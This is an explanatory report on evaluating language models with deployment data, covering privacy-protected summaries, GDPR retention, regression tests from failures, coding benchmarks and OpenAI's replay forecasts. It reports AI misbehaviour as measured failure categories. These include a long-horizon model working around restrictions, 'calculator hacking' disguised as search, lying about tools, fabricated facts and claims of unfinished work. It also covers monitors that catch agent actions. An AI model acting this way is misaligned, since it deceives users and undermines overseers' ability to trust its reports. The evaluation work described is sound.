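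Free-text summaries are much harder to protect. In Urania, Google's system for producing them, software adds noise when finding the cluster centres and drops clusters whose noisy size is too small. A model then picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and software adds noise to the keyword counts. Finally, a model writes each cluster's summary using only the most frequent keywords. Because this model never receives a conversation, the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

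Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public set of chats and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified Clio it still captured:

| Privacy setting | ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Share of topics captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | None | None | 0.907 |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 0.723 |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 0.461 |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 0.271 |
| High | 2 | 1 | 0.078 |

At the strictest setting, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Unusual uses, which a developer looking for unfamiliar failures most wants to see, are likely to be among the first to disappear. A model acting as judge preferred the remaining summaries to the unprotected ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons, although it gave both kinds very low scores for how well they described the conversations.

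The guarantee is also weaker than the label "high" suggests. The ε values of the separate steps add up, and the strictest setting totals about 5 when the steps for cluster sizes and the keyword list are included. Since *e*⁵ is about 148, including one conversation could make a result up to about 148 times as likely. The guarantee applies to each conversation rather than each user, so for someone with ten conversations in the data, the limit rises to about ε = 50.

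Even so, a weak guarantee hindered the attack. When Annamalai and colleagues tried it on Urania at ε = 25, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's answers were correct, depending on the model, compared with 100% against Clio. At ε = 50, 58% to 100% were correct. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) describes Google's later use of Urania to study what people ask image generators for.

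### Replay needs the text itself

Summaries can guide the writing of a test set. If a cluster shows that many people ask about shop opening hours, an employee or a model can write new questions of that kind without using any user's words. Anthropic used clusters of real use to inform 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in a test of which tasks Claude Mythos Preview prefers, according to *Clio*, a third-party summary of the model's system card.

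But a cluster description won't reproduce Daniel's failure, which depended on the order of his two questions and on what the page left out. Someone writing new questions about opening hours might never combine these details. Newly written questions also can't provide a failure rate.

Replay requires the developer to keep the conversation and feed it to a model. Minimum cluster sizes offer no protection here, because each prefix is one person's conversation. Differential privacy covers only what the developer publishes at the end, so a developer can publish well-protected summaries and still store many readable prefixes. Liu and colleagues note that their differential privacy guarantee doesn't address the risks of collecting the conversations centrally or of someone drawing inferences from the stored text.

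For those prefixes, the main protections are the user's permission, de-identification, short retention and strict limits on access. Using models as graders also protects privacy, because a model can label 200,000 replies without an employee reading any of them. Williams and colleagues publish only aggregate rates and comparisons from about 1.3 million conversations. Someone may still have to read a few conversations when an audit finds an unfamiliar failure or a grader's label looks wrong.

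Replay also creates new copies of what users disclosed. The candidate model's reply may repeat that Daniel's daughter needs an inhaler, and its chain of thought may include inferences that go beyond what he wrote. If the model has live web search during the test, it may put those details into a query and send them to another company. The developer has to protect and eventually delete these outputs along with the prefixes.

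### Purpose, retention and deletion

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous data. In draft guidelines from 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, sets three criteria for anonymity. As Anthropic summarises them, the data must contain no combination of attributes unique to one person, must not be matchable to information about that person held elsewhere, and must not support a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual. A cluster description can plausibly meet all three criteria, but fifteen messages about a custody dispute almost certainly can't, even without names. The GDPR therefore probably applies to much of a developer's replay data.

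Under the GDPR, a company must state its purpose for collecting personal data. It can reuse the data only for compatible purposes, unless it has fresh consent or a specific law allows the reuse. Compatibility depends partly on what users could expect, how sensitive the data is and what safeguards the company applies. Testing the next version of the same chatbot is fairly close to the original purpose. But Daniel's message contains health data, which companies may process only on special grounds such as explicit consent.

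The law sets no fixed retention period, but a company may keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, and users can often demand deletion. Hard-prompt sets are hard to reconcile with these rules because their value comes from running the same prompts on every new model for years. To delete a user's prefix on request, the developer has to know which prefix is theirs, and de-identification is supposed to remove that link. The GDPR doesn't require a company to keep identifying details solely to handle such requests. A well de-identified prefix may therefore stay in the test set after the user's account is deleted.

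In its 2025 help pages, OpenAI promised to remove deleted chats within 30 days, unless it had already de-identified them and separated them from the account, or had to keep them for legal or security reasons. Under terms announced in August 2025, Anthropic keeps consumer chats for up to five years if the user allows their use in training, and for 30 days otherwise. If the user deletes a chat, Anthropic excludes it from future training.

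A court can override a company's promise to delete users' chats. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023 and wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to erase. The order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI's general duty to keep new logs ended in September 2025, but it still had to keep those it had already preserved.

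The dispute then turned to whether OpenAI had to hand over logs. In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered it to give the news organisations a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026, relying in part on the de-identification and on a protective order that restricts who can see the logs. The results of Lermen and colleagues suggest that restricting access protects users more dependably than de-identification does. Future litigants can also seek any conversations that a developer keeps for testing.

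### What limited access costs

Restricting who can read conversations makes faults harder to find. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs made some of Claude's replies worse, and users complained for weeks before Anthropic identified the causes. In its postmortem that September, Anthropic explained that its tests had missed the decline users were reporting and that the bugs affected different platforms at different rates. It also said that privacy controls limit when engineers can look at user conversations, especially ones users haven't submitted as feedback, which kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs.

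The postmortem does not estimate how much time this added, and three overlapping bugs would have made the diagnosis slow anyway. But it shows that when staff may read a conversation only after a user reports it, engineers can most easily investigate failures that users notice and cannot examine a false answer that satisfied the user.

Summaries have a similar drawback. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that a badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. A model told to name a problem in every conversation will name one even where nothing went wrong, so the summary will make failures look far more common than they are. The outside researchers first checked their questions on WildChat, where they could read the chats. Some questions that worked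 well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

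## Building test sets from failures seen in use

When developers find a failure in users' conversations, they can turn it into a test and run it on every later model, much as software companies keep a test for each bug they have fixed.

### From a bad reply to a permanent test

To keep Daniel's Sunday question as a test, an engineer first has to reproduce the failure. Models choose their words partly at random, so a model that invented Sunday hours once may not do so again. If it does so in 20% of attempts, a single rerun will miss the failure 80% of the time, while ten reruns will all miss it only about 11% of the time. The test should therefore run the same prefix, including the web page, several times and record the share of failures.

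The engineer then removes Daniel's details. Rewriting can go further here than in a replay meant for forecasting, because a test only has to trigger the failure, not resemble typical use. The engineer can change the inhaler to a prescription and invent a street, but has to rerun the test after each change to check that the failure still occurs. The model may have guessed only because the request sounded urgent, and a rewrite could remove that urgency.

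The next step is to write the pass condition, the rule for deciding whether a reply passes. "The reply gives no Sunday hours" is too strict, because it would fail a model that says many pharmacies open at ten on Sundays but that this page doesn't list the hours. "The reply doesn't claim that the page lists Sunday hours" is closer to the fault. Mistakes at this step are common even in well-known tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of problems that models often failed in a widely used coding benchmark, and at least 59.4% of those problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. The same problem affected OpenAI's own set of prompts about hateful content. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on it, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow.

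The engineer also writes variants, so that a model can't pass just by handling one pharmacy correctly. Some test for the same fault with different details, for example by asking about a library on a public holiday. At least one should use a page that does list Sunday hours, because otherwise a model that always refuses to give opening hours would get a perfect score.

Developers then run the finished test on each new model, and sometimes more often. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) describe a coding-agent test set that they run every night to catch faults in new versions of their own agent. A model also writes a review of each run, because a pass or fail doesn't show whether the agent ignored an instruction along the way.

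### Hard prompts beside live traffic

A model's score on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts is the share of its replies in which a grader finds nothing that the company's rules forbid.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives scores of this kind together with estimates from live traffic, which developers rarely publish for the same update. It compares the GPT-5 version of 15 August 2025 with an update that OpenAI released on 3 October. Each hard set had more than 1,000 conversations. Here the scores appear as failures:

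| Subject | Failures on the hard set, August | Failures on the hard set, October | Fall on the hard set | Estimated fall in traffic | Share of all messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% | 0.01% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 3% | 94% | about 80% | 0.03% |

The 73% is thousands of times higher than the failure rate in ordinary use. Messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania make up about 10 in every 100,000, so even if the August model had failed on all of them, its failure rate across all replies would have been about 0.01%. OpenAI published only the percentage by which the failure rate fell in traffic, so the actual rates remain unknown. It also warned that its estimates could change materially, since conversations this rare are hard to detect and count.

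Both measures show that the model improved, but for two of the three subjects the hard set shows a larger improvement. How OpenAI selected the test cases probably explains part of the gap. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI had just created the tests for mental health and emotional reliance from cases its existing models handled badly. It then ran the August model on them retrospectively, so that model's scores were bound to be low. On two self-harm sets that OpenAI already had, scores rose only from 87% to 93% and from 81% to 89%. This comparison is imperfect because the traffic figure for self-harm also includes the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI introduced around the same time.

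OpenAI also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. They found that the newer model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o. Two experts agreed on a reply 71% to 77% of the time, so a pass condition on subjects like these partly reflects whose judgement the developer adopted.

### Tests from long agent runs

An agent can fail through a sequence of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for very long tasks that, during limited internal use, worked around restrictions in ways existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and wrote new adversarial tests from these incidents. It reasoned that tests should match real use in both the kind and the length of the runs. The pass condition for such a test has to cover the whole trajectory,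 including whether the agent reached a forbidden result through several permitted actions.

OpenAI found that improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour in later use. It gave no figures, and it had also retrained the model and added monitoring, so outsiders can't tell how much the tests contributed.

OpenAI also reconstructed a few of the settings in which the model had misbehaved, and let it work in them again under a new monitor. The monitor caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. But the model might not repeat the original action, because of randomness and because the reconstruction was imperfect. If an agent behaves well the second time, the fault may be gone, or the rebuilt setting may lack whatever provoked it. Repeated runs help with the randomness, but not with a missing file or a service that now responds differently.

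### Benchmarks from coding logs

Programmers' requests to coding agents are easier to turn into tests, because software companies already have automated checks for their code. Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark *ProdCodeBench* from requests that programmers at Meta typed to a coding assistant. They began with tens of thousands of code changes and kept those that Meta had accepted into its code and that came from one conversation with a single message. For each task, they remove the accepted change from the current code and give an agent the programmer's original words. The agent passes if its own changes make the code pass checks that fail without the accepted change.

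The researchers spent most of their effort on filtering requests. They used a model to discard those that no automated check could settle, such as edits to documentation. On a sample of 100 requests, its decisions matched the joint verdict of two human reviewers 87 times. The reviewers had agreed with each other 85 times before discussion. The researchers also removed requests that named the accepted change by its number, because an agent could look up the number and copy the answer. They ran each check several times because some checks in an earlier version of the process had failed due to a timeout or a crash, and an agent could later pass those without changing anything.

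This left 132 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within about one percentage point of each other, and two smaller Claude models scored clearly lower. With this many tasks, each score has a standard error of about 4 points from chance alone, so the benchmark can't rank the top three. On an earlier edition, four models scored between 53.2% and 72.2%.

These tasks come from deployment data, but they aren't a collection of failures, because a request qualifies only if it led to accepted code. If the agent failed and the programmer gave up, the session is excluded because there is no accepted solution to check against. Long conversations are excluded too. For *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) collected 4,782 sessions from JetBrains programming tools and found that 33% had at least three messages from the user.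 In these sessions, people moved between asking questions, planning, reviewing and editing. Three public collections of long sessions showed markedly different patterns, so the researchers recommend stating what kind of use each benchmark is meant to represent.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in agents, has a similar benchmark called CursorBench. Jain (2026) explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the tasks come from sessions of Cursor's own engineers, with software tracing accepted code back to the request that produced it. The requests are short and often vague. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes a task that consists of an error report and the word "fix", and another in which the user blames the wrong part of the program. Cursor uses agents as graders because such requests have many good solutions.

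Jain reports that CursorBench's model rankings match developers' experience more closely than those of public benchmarks. Cursor still runs experiments on live traffic to catch changes that look correct to a grader but make the product worse to use. Outsiders have few ways to check the rankings. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, takes its CursorBench results from Cursor's leaderboard. Meta has not released its tasks.

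### How a set of old failures misleads

Choosing prompts because a model failed on them makes the next result look better even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model fails at random on 10% of 10,000 prompts, and the developer keeps the 1,000 failures. If the same model is rerun on those prompts, it will fail on about 100, so its score rises from 0% to 90%. Real failures are less random, so the jump is smaller. Rerunning the old model gives a fairer starting score, but the set remains biased towards that model's lasting weaknesses.

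Hard test sets also become easy, as OpenAI found with its earlier standard tests. Four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, passed every Challenging Prompt about extremism. Over the same releases, Williams and colleagues found extremist content in live replies at rates of 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000. The lowest rate is based on very few cases, but a test set on which every model scores 100% cannot show any change between them. GPT-5.5 then scored 92.5% on extremism, which is a reason to keep running tests that every recent model has passed.

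Leakage, the presence of test material in a model's training data, can raise scores without any improvement in real use. Developers who use deployment data are especially at risk because they often train and test on the same logs. In *Introducing Grok 4.5*, its announcement of a model it trained with SpaceXAI, Cursor disclosed that an earlier copy of its own code had accidentally entered the training data. Cursor's benchmark, CursorBench, was private, which protected it from other companies' training data, but the copied code still gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size. Cursor therefore left out the score and removed the data for future models.

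A test set built from earlier models' failures can't test for a new kind of failure, because no old conversation contains it. For example, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues know of no earlier model in the series that did this.

### Separating and renewing the data

A developer can reduce leakage by splitting data by date, training on conversations from before a cutoff and testing on later ones. The training data may still contain close copies of the test conversations. People paste the same contract into a chat in March and again in May. Code also changes slowly, so training an agent on January's version of a program gives it much of the information it needs for a task from April. The cutoff has to move with each model, or last year's test conversations will end up in this year's training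 data.

If one user submits the same contract repeatedly, holding out users prevents it from appearing in both the training and test data. The developer assigns some users to testing and keeps all their conversations out of training. Colleagues may still share documents, so for business products it is safer to hold out whole companies. Thousands of strangers may also copy the same popular prompt, so some overlap can remain. The developer also needs to know which conversations belong to which user, but de-identification is supposed to weaken that link.

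Replacing tasks regularly helps with both saturation and leakage. Cursor does this every few months, and Meta has to do it because some of its programming tools expire within 30 days to a year and old tasks stop working. Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark for agents, removed eight tasks for its version 4.0, including two that every model of the latest generation had solved in all five attempts and two whose solutions were publicly available online. But scores from different editions aren't comparable. Cursor reports a score of 48.6% for the later Grok 4.7 on CursorBench 4.1, which can't be compared with scores on version 3. A developer can relate scores from two editions by running several older models on both, but this costs more and is possible only while those models remain available.

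Renewing the test set also adds only failures of models that people have already used. To find failures that first appear in the candidate model, the developer has to run it on conversations not chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI reports results from both Challenging Prompts and deployment simulation in the GPT-5.6 card. Williams and colleagues had found that deployment simulation was better at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common.

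## Replaying past conversations with an unreleased model

Testing a candidate model on old failures shows whether it repeats them, but not how often it will fail in ordinary use. To forecast that, a developer can have the model answer a random sample of recent messages and count the failures. Williams and colleagues tested this method on OpenAI's models, and their forecasts usually got the direction of large changes right. For the one release with registered forecasts, though, they were no more accurate overall than assuming the new model would fail as often as the old one.

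### The five steps

Call the released model Y and the candidate model X. The notation X→Y means that X answers prefixes from Y's deployment, so 5.4→5.2 is GPT-5.4 answering messages that people had sent to GPT-5.2. The developer then works through five steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with Y, in the product where X will run. Keep each conversation up to the sampled message and discard the rest.
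2. Have X write the next reply to each prefix, in a setting as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search these replies for unwanted behaviour that is not yet on the list of failure categories.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the grader for every category, and count the failures. In each category, the failure rate in the replay, *r*(X→Y), is the forecast of *r*(X), the rate once X is in use.
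5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with X and compare the two rates.

The researchers use the unadjusted replay rate as the forecast. This works only if people send X messages similar to those they sent Y, and if X behaves in the replay as it does in the live product. The replay also stops after one reply, so it leaves out how users respond to X. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

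### How OpenAI tested the forecasts

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four "Thinking" models, which write a chain of thought before they reply.

| Model | Dates of the conversations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | 200,000 |
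| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | 700,000 |

Each of the three later models has a forecast for each of 20 failure categories, based on its predecessor's conversations, which makes 60 forecasts to compare with live rates. Eleven categories are kinds of content that OpenAI's rules forbid, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished a task that the model hasn't done. GPT-5 Thinking graded all 20 categories and labelled only the last reply in each conversation.

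The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after those models had been in use. They registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the Open Science Framework, a public service for recording predictions and planned analyses before seeing the results. Registration makes it harder to pick the most flattering analysis afterwards.

A replay takes a lot of computing, so it should be more accurate than forecasts that take less. The forecast that takes the least is the previous model's live rate, which a developer already has. The researchers also compared the replay with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of hard prompts, which covers nine of the eleven kinds of forbidden content.

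The researchers had to convert the hard-prompt scores into live failure rates. For each category they took the three earlier models and fitted the line

log *q* = *α* log *x* + *β*

where *x* is the share of hard prompts on which a model failed and *q* is its live failure rate. They then put GPT-5.4's hard-prompt result into the formula. Three points are very few for fitting a line, and the results were sometimes odd. GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt about non-violent crime, so the line gave a live rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4.

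### Two ways to score a forecast

For hateful content, the replay forecast for GPT-5.4 was 25.1 per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 39.0. GPT-5.2's live rate had been 17.9.

The symmetric multiplicative error is the larger of the forecast and true rates divided by the smaller. For the replay it is 39.0 / 25.1 = 1.55, and for GPT-5.2's rate it is 39.0 / 17.9 = 2.18. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast of half or twice the true rate scores 2. A rate of zero would make the ratio infinite, so the researchers add half a failure to each count and one reply to each total before dividing.

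For the registered tests they used the binomial negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the observed count is under a forecast. If a forecast gives each reply a probability *p* of failing, and *K* of *N* replies fail, the score is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Lower is better. The researchers divide this by *N*, but the numbers are easier to read for 100,000 replies, of which 39 contain hateful content:

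| Forecast for hateful content | Rate per 100,000 | Multiplicative error | Log-likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay (5.4→5.2) | 25.1 | 1.55 | 348.4 |
| Hard-prompt estimate | 18.6 | 2.10 | 353.6 |
| GPT-5.2's live rate | 17.9 | 2.18 | 354.4 |
| A perfect forecast | 39.0 | 1.00 | 345.1 |

The replay forecast scores 6.0 points better than the forecast based on GPT-5.2's rate. Since the scores are natural logarithms, the observed count was about 400 (*e*⁶) times as probable under the replay forecast.

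The two measures can rank the same errors differently because the multiplicative error treats rare and common failures alike, while the log-likelihood gives common ones far more weight. The replay forecast for extremist content was too low by a factor of 3.5 (1.3 against 4.6 per 100,000), which lowers the log-likelihood by 2.5 points compared with a perfect forecast. "Fabricated facts" covers replies that present a claim as true when the model's own chain of thought indicates it is not. The forecast for this category was too low by a smaller factor, 2.5 (127.2 against 322.3 per 100,000), but it lowers the log-likelihood by about 105 points because the failure is much more common.

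### Direction of change

Before a release, a developer first wants to know which failures will become more common. To find out, the researchers compared replay rates for the old and new models, so a bias that affects both equally cancels out. Among the nine kinds of content with hard prompts, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases over the three releases. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the hard prompts 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

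Three of the five cases behind the gap between 12 and 7 correct predictions concerned extremism. All four models had passed every hard prompt on extremism, so those prompts predicted no change each time, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without those three cases, the replay was right in 9 of 10 and the hard prompts in 7 of 10, a difference that could easily be luck. The three cases still count against hard prompts as a forecasting tool, but they are weak evidence that a replay would beat a hard-prompt set that still distinguished between models.

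For smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance. The replay was right in 8 of 14 cases and the hard prompts in 9. These errors matter less for a release decision because the changes are so small, such as from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000.

### How close the forecast rates came

Over all 60 forecasts, the median multiplicative error was 1.5, and the correlation between forecast and live rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Failure rates range from about one in a million to hundreds per 100,000, so even a forecast that only separates rare failures from common ones will correlate strongly with the live rates.

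The previous model's rates do this too. Using the published figures for GPT-5.4, the median error works out at about 1.5 for the replay and also about 1.5 for GPT-5.2's live rates. The replay had the better log-likelihood score in 11 of the 20 categories. Its average score was slightly worse, however, because a few categories dominate the total:

| Category | GPT-5.4's live rate | Replay forecast | GPT-5.2's live rate | Replay's score compared with GPT-5.2's rate |
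|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | 99.6 worse |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 57.0 worse |
| Concealing uncertainty | 246.8 | 339.0 | 244.0 | 13.8 worse |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 17.6 | 22.6 | 45.0 | 10.3 better |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | 97.4 better |
| Other 15 categories | | | | 1.8 worse |

(The rates and score differences are per 100,000 replies.)

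The researchers used a sign-flip test to check whether an average difference like this could be due to chance. If neither forecast were better, each category's difference would be equally likely to favour either one. They therefore computed the average for every possible combination of signs, about a million for 20 categories. In 66% of these combinations, the average favoured the replay at least as strongly as the real average did (*p* = 0.66), so the test does not support the claim that replay is the better forecast overall.

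The table also includes the method's best result, its forecast for "lying about tools", the failure in Daniel's pharmacy conversation. The rate of this failure more than tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the replay forecast came within 5% of the new rate. A developer who relied on the GPT-5.2 rate would have missed the increase.

The worst result is for calculator hacking, the disguised use of the web browser as a calculator. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it was the most common misaligned behaviour OpenAI tracked. Its rate fell to 11.0 per 100,000 in GPT-5.2, and the replay forecast a further fall to 1.7 in GPT-5.4. Instead, it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far a developer can rely on the method in its current form.

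They also point out that the replay does better where rates change most. The replay forecast was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and in 3 of the other 9. Splitting the categories this way favours the replay in the first group by construction, since the old rate is off by a factor of at least 1.5 in every category there. The developer also learns which categories belong to which group only after the release.

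Before the release, the developer can see only which forecasts differ from the current rate. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's live rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The live rate then moved in the forecast direction in five cases. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the replay had predicted an improvement, but the failure became more common. Eight cases are too few to establish an error rate, but they suggest that a developer should check a forecast of a large improvement before relying on it.

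### Changes to the registered forecasts

Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release they made the replay more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts with the same categories, measurement period and tests. According to the paper's appendix, nobody on the team looked at the live results until 21 April. The team therefore made the revised forecasts without seeing the outcomes, but not entirely before the release.

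The team then found two mistakes while analysing the results. They had computed the hard-prompt estimates incorrectly, and fixing this made those estimates more accurate. They had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had made the replay look better by comparison. The appendix gives the results at each stage:

| Version of the analysis | Replay against GPT-5.2's live rates | Replay against hard prompts |
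|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | *p* = 0.64 | *p* = 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before anyone saw the outcomes | *p* = 0.20 | *p* = 0.006 |
| Final, corrected after the team saw the outcomes | *p* = 0.66 | *p* = 0.047 |

The copying mistake alone accounts for the rise in the first column from 0.20 in the April version to 0.66 in the final one. Correcting the figure changes which method has the better average score, from the replay to GPT-5.2's rates.

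In the final comparison with hard prompts, the replay's advantage has a p-value of about 0.047, just below the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Nine categories give 512 combinations of signs, and 24 of them favoured the replay at least as strongly as the real data did. Williams and colleagues write that this result should not count as confirmatory. A confirmatory test requires researchers to fix the whole analysis before seeing the outcomes, and they changed one side of the comparison afterwards. The change went against their own method, so there is little reason to suspect them of steering the result. But one more correction could have moved the p-value above the threshold. The forecasts that OpenAI had on the day of release did not significantly beat either alternative.

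OpenAI's public summary is less complete. It states that the company "pre-registered" the GPT-5.4 predictions but doesn't mention that the company revised them after the release. It reports the median error of 1.5 and the replay's advantage over both alternatives in categories that changed a lot, and it acknowledges that the largest errors can be about ten times the median. It omits that, across all categories, the replay did no better than the previous model's rates.

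Press coverage simplified the results further. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% and 54% figures but describes the hard prompts as standard tests and omits the previous model's rates. A reader of either account would probably conclude that the replay clearly forecasts better than anything developers had before, but the paper's own tests don't support that.

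### Separating environment error from prefix shift

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the live service (environment error) or because people sent the new model different conversations from those replayed (prefix shift). After GPT-5.4 had been in use for a few weeks, the researchers could separate the two by replaying it on its own users' conversations (5.4→5.4).

| Rates compared | What differs between them | Error measured |
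|---|---|---|
| 5.4→5.4 and live GPT-5.4 | The setting in which the model runs | Environment error |
| 5.4→5.2 and 5.4→5.4 | The conversations | Prefix shift |
| 5.4→5.2 and live GPT-5.4 | Both | Full forecast error |

As ratios, the two parts multiply to give the whole:

*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4→5.4)] × [*r*(5.4→5.4) / *r*(5.4)]

The two errors can also cancel out. Suppose a failure has a live rate of 40 per 100,000. Replaying the model on its own conversations gives a rate of 20 per 100,000, and replaying it on the older conversations gives a forecast of 36. That forecast looks excellent, at 0.9 times the true rate, but only because the replay setting halved the rate and the older conversations raised it by a factor of 1.8. The next forecast could be far off if either error changes.

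For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the replay environment. Williams and colleagues estimate that in a perfectly realistic environment, the worst forecast in any category would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Since the forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, the replay environment must have reduced that behaviour at least eightfold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the system that serves ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. Simulating tools realistically is harder, because a tool's response can depend on files or websites that have changed since the original conversation.

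The balance between the two errors may be different for other releases. The paper gives two sets of replay rates for GPT-5.2. One comes from the forecast based on GPT-5.1's conversations. The other appears in the comparison with GPT-5.4 and seems to come from GPT-5.2's own conversations:

| Failures per 100,000 replies by GPT-5.2 | Replay on GPT-5.1's conversations | Replay on its own conversations | Live rate |
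|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden sexual content | 37.8 | 100.3 | 88.7 |
| Help with violent crime | 6.2 | 26.2 | 24.9 |

Replaying the new model's own conversations gives rates close to the live rates in both categories. If the researchers used the same software for both replays, the error came almost entirely from the difference in conversations. That difference would also explain why the replay got the direction wrong for sexual content in GPT-5.2, its only such mistake among the 13 large changes. A developer can fix software but can't obtain the new model's conversations before the release. More recent conversations from the old model may reduce the difference.

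A developer can still estimate the environment error in advance by replaying the old model on its own conversations and comparing the result with its live rate. The same replay can also be used to correct the forecast. For hateful content, GPT-5.2's replay rate on its own conversations was 14.3 per 100,000, and GPT-5.4's rate on the same conversations was 25.1, or 1.76 times as high. Multiplying GPT-5.2's live rate by 1.76 gives about 31, which is closer to GPT-5.4's actual live rate of 39.0 than the original forecast of 25.1.

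Applying the same correction to all nine categories with hard prompts reduced the median error for GPT-5.4 from about 1.5 to about 1.25, but made some forecasts worse, including the one for sexual content. This result was calculated after the fact on a handful of categories. The correction also assumes that the replay setting distorts both models' behaviour equally, which is least likely to hold when the new model uses its tools differently from the old one.

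### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has published replay results in several system cards since the study's last release. In the GPT-5.5 card of April 2026, OpenAI used GPT-5.4's conversations to forecast that about 56 in 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would break its rules on harassment. It called the method experimental and said some estimates had significant biases. It also suspected that de-identifying the conversations was causing some replies to be wrongly flagged for fabricated facts, perhaps at different rates for the two models.

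OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a more developed version of this method for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models released together. OpenAI now replays the same conversations with both the old model and the new one, and compares the results to remove errors that affect both. It expected about as much forbidden content overall as from GPT-5.5, but expected sexual content to rise from about 50 to 70 per 100,000 replies and harmful replies about mental health to fall from about 30 to 20. It also expected the rate of misrepresenting finished work to fall by about 30% and the rate of concealing uncertainty to fall by about 10%.

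Some of these four changes may be due to chance. OpenAI tested each category at the 10% level and did not correct for the number of tests, so about one test in ten would have looked significant even if nothing had changed. With 20 categories, as in the original study, that would be about two false positives.

The GPT-5.6 card also compares a replay of GPT-5.5 on its own conversations with that model's real use. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content, and most errors were small enough to be due to chance. For deception and similar behaviours, the median error was a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large to be due to chance. The replay of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking. An earlier version of the replay underestimated this behaviour in GPT-5.4. OpenAI has since changed the method, but only a count from live conversations could confirm that the behaviour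 has gone.

The card contains no check of the GPT-5.5 forecasts against live rates. OpenAI says it had changed the replay too much since April for a fair comparison to be feasible, and that it will prioritize such checks in future cards. The harassment forecast was 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 and is 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI expected the two models to produce about the same amount of forbidden content overall. Most of that difference probably comes from the change in measurement method.

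If OpenAI changes the replay method with every release, outsiders never find out how accurate the last forecast was. A developer can avoid this by keeping the old version of the replay and its graders until it has checked the forecasts made with them. OpenAI still has good reasons to keep improving the replay, and the improvements may well make each new forecast better.

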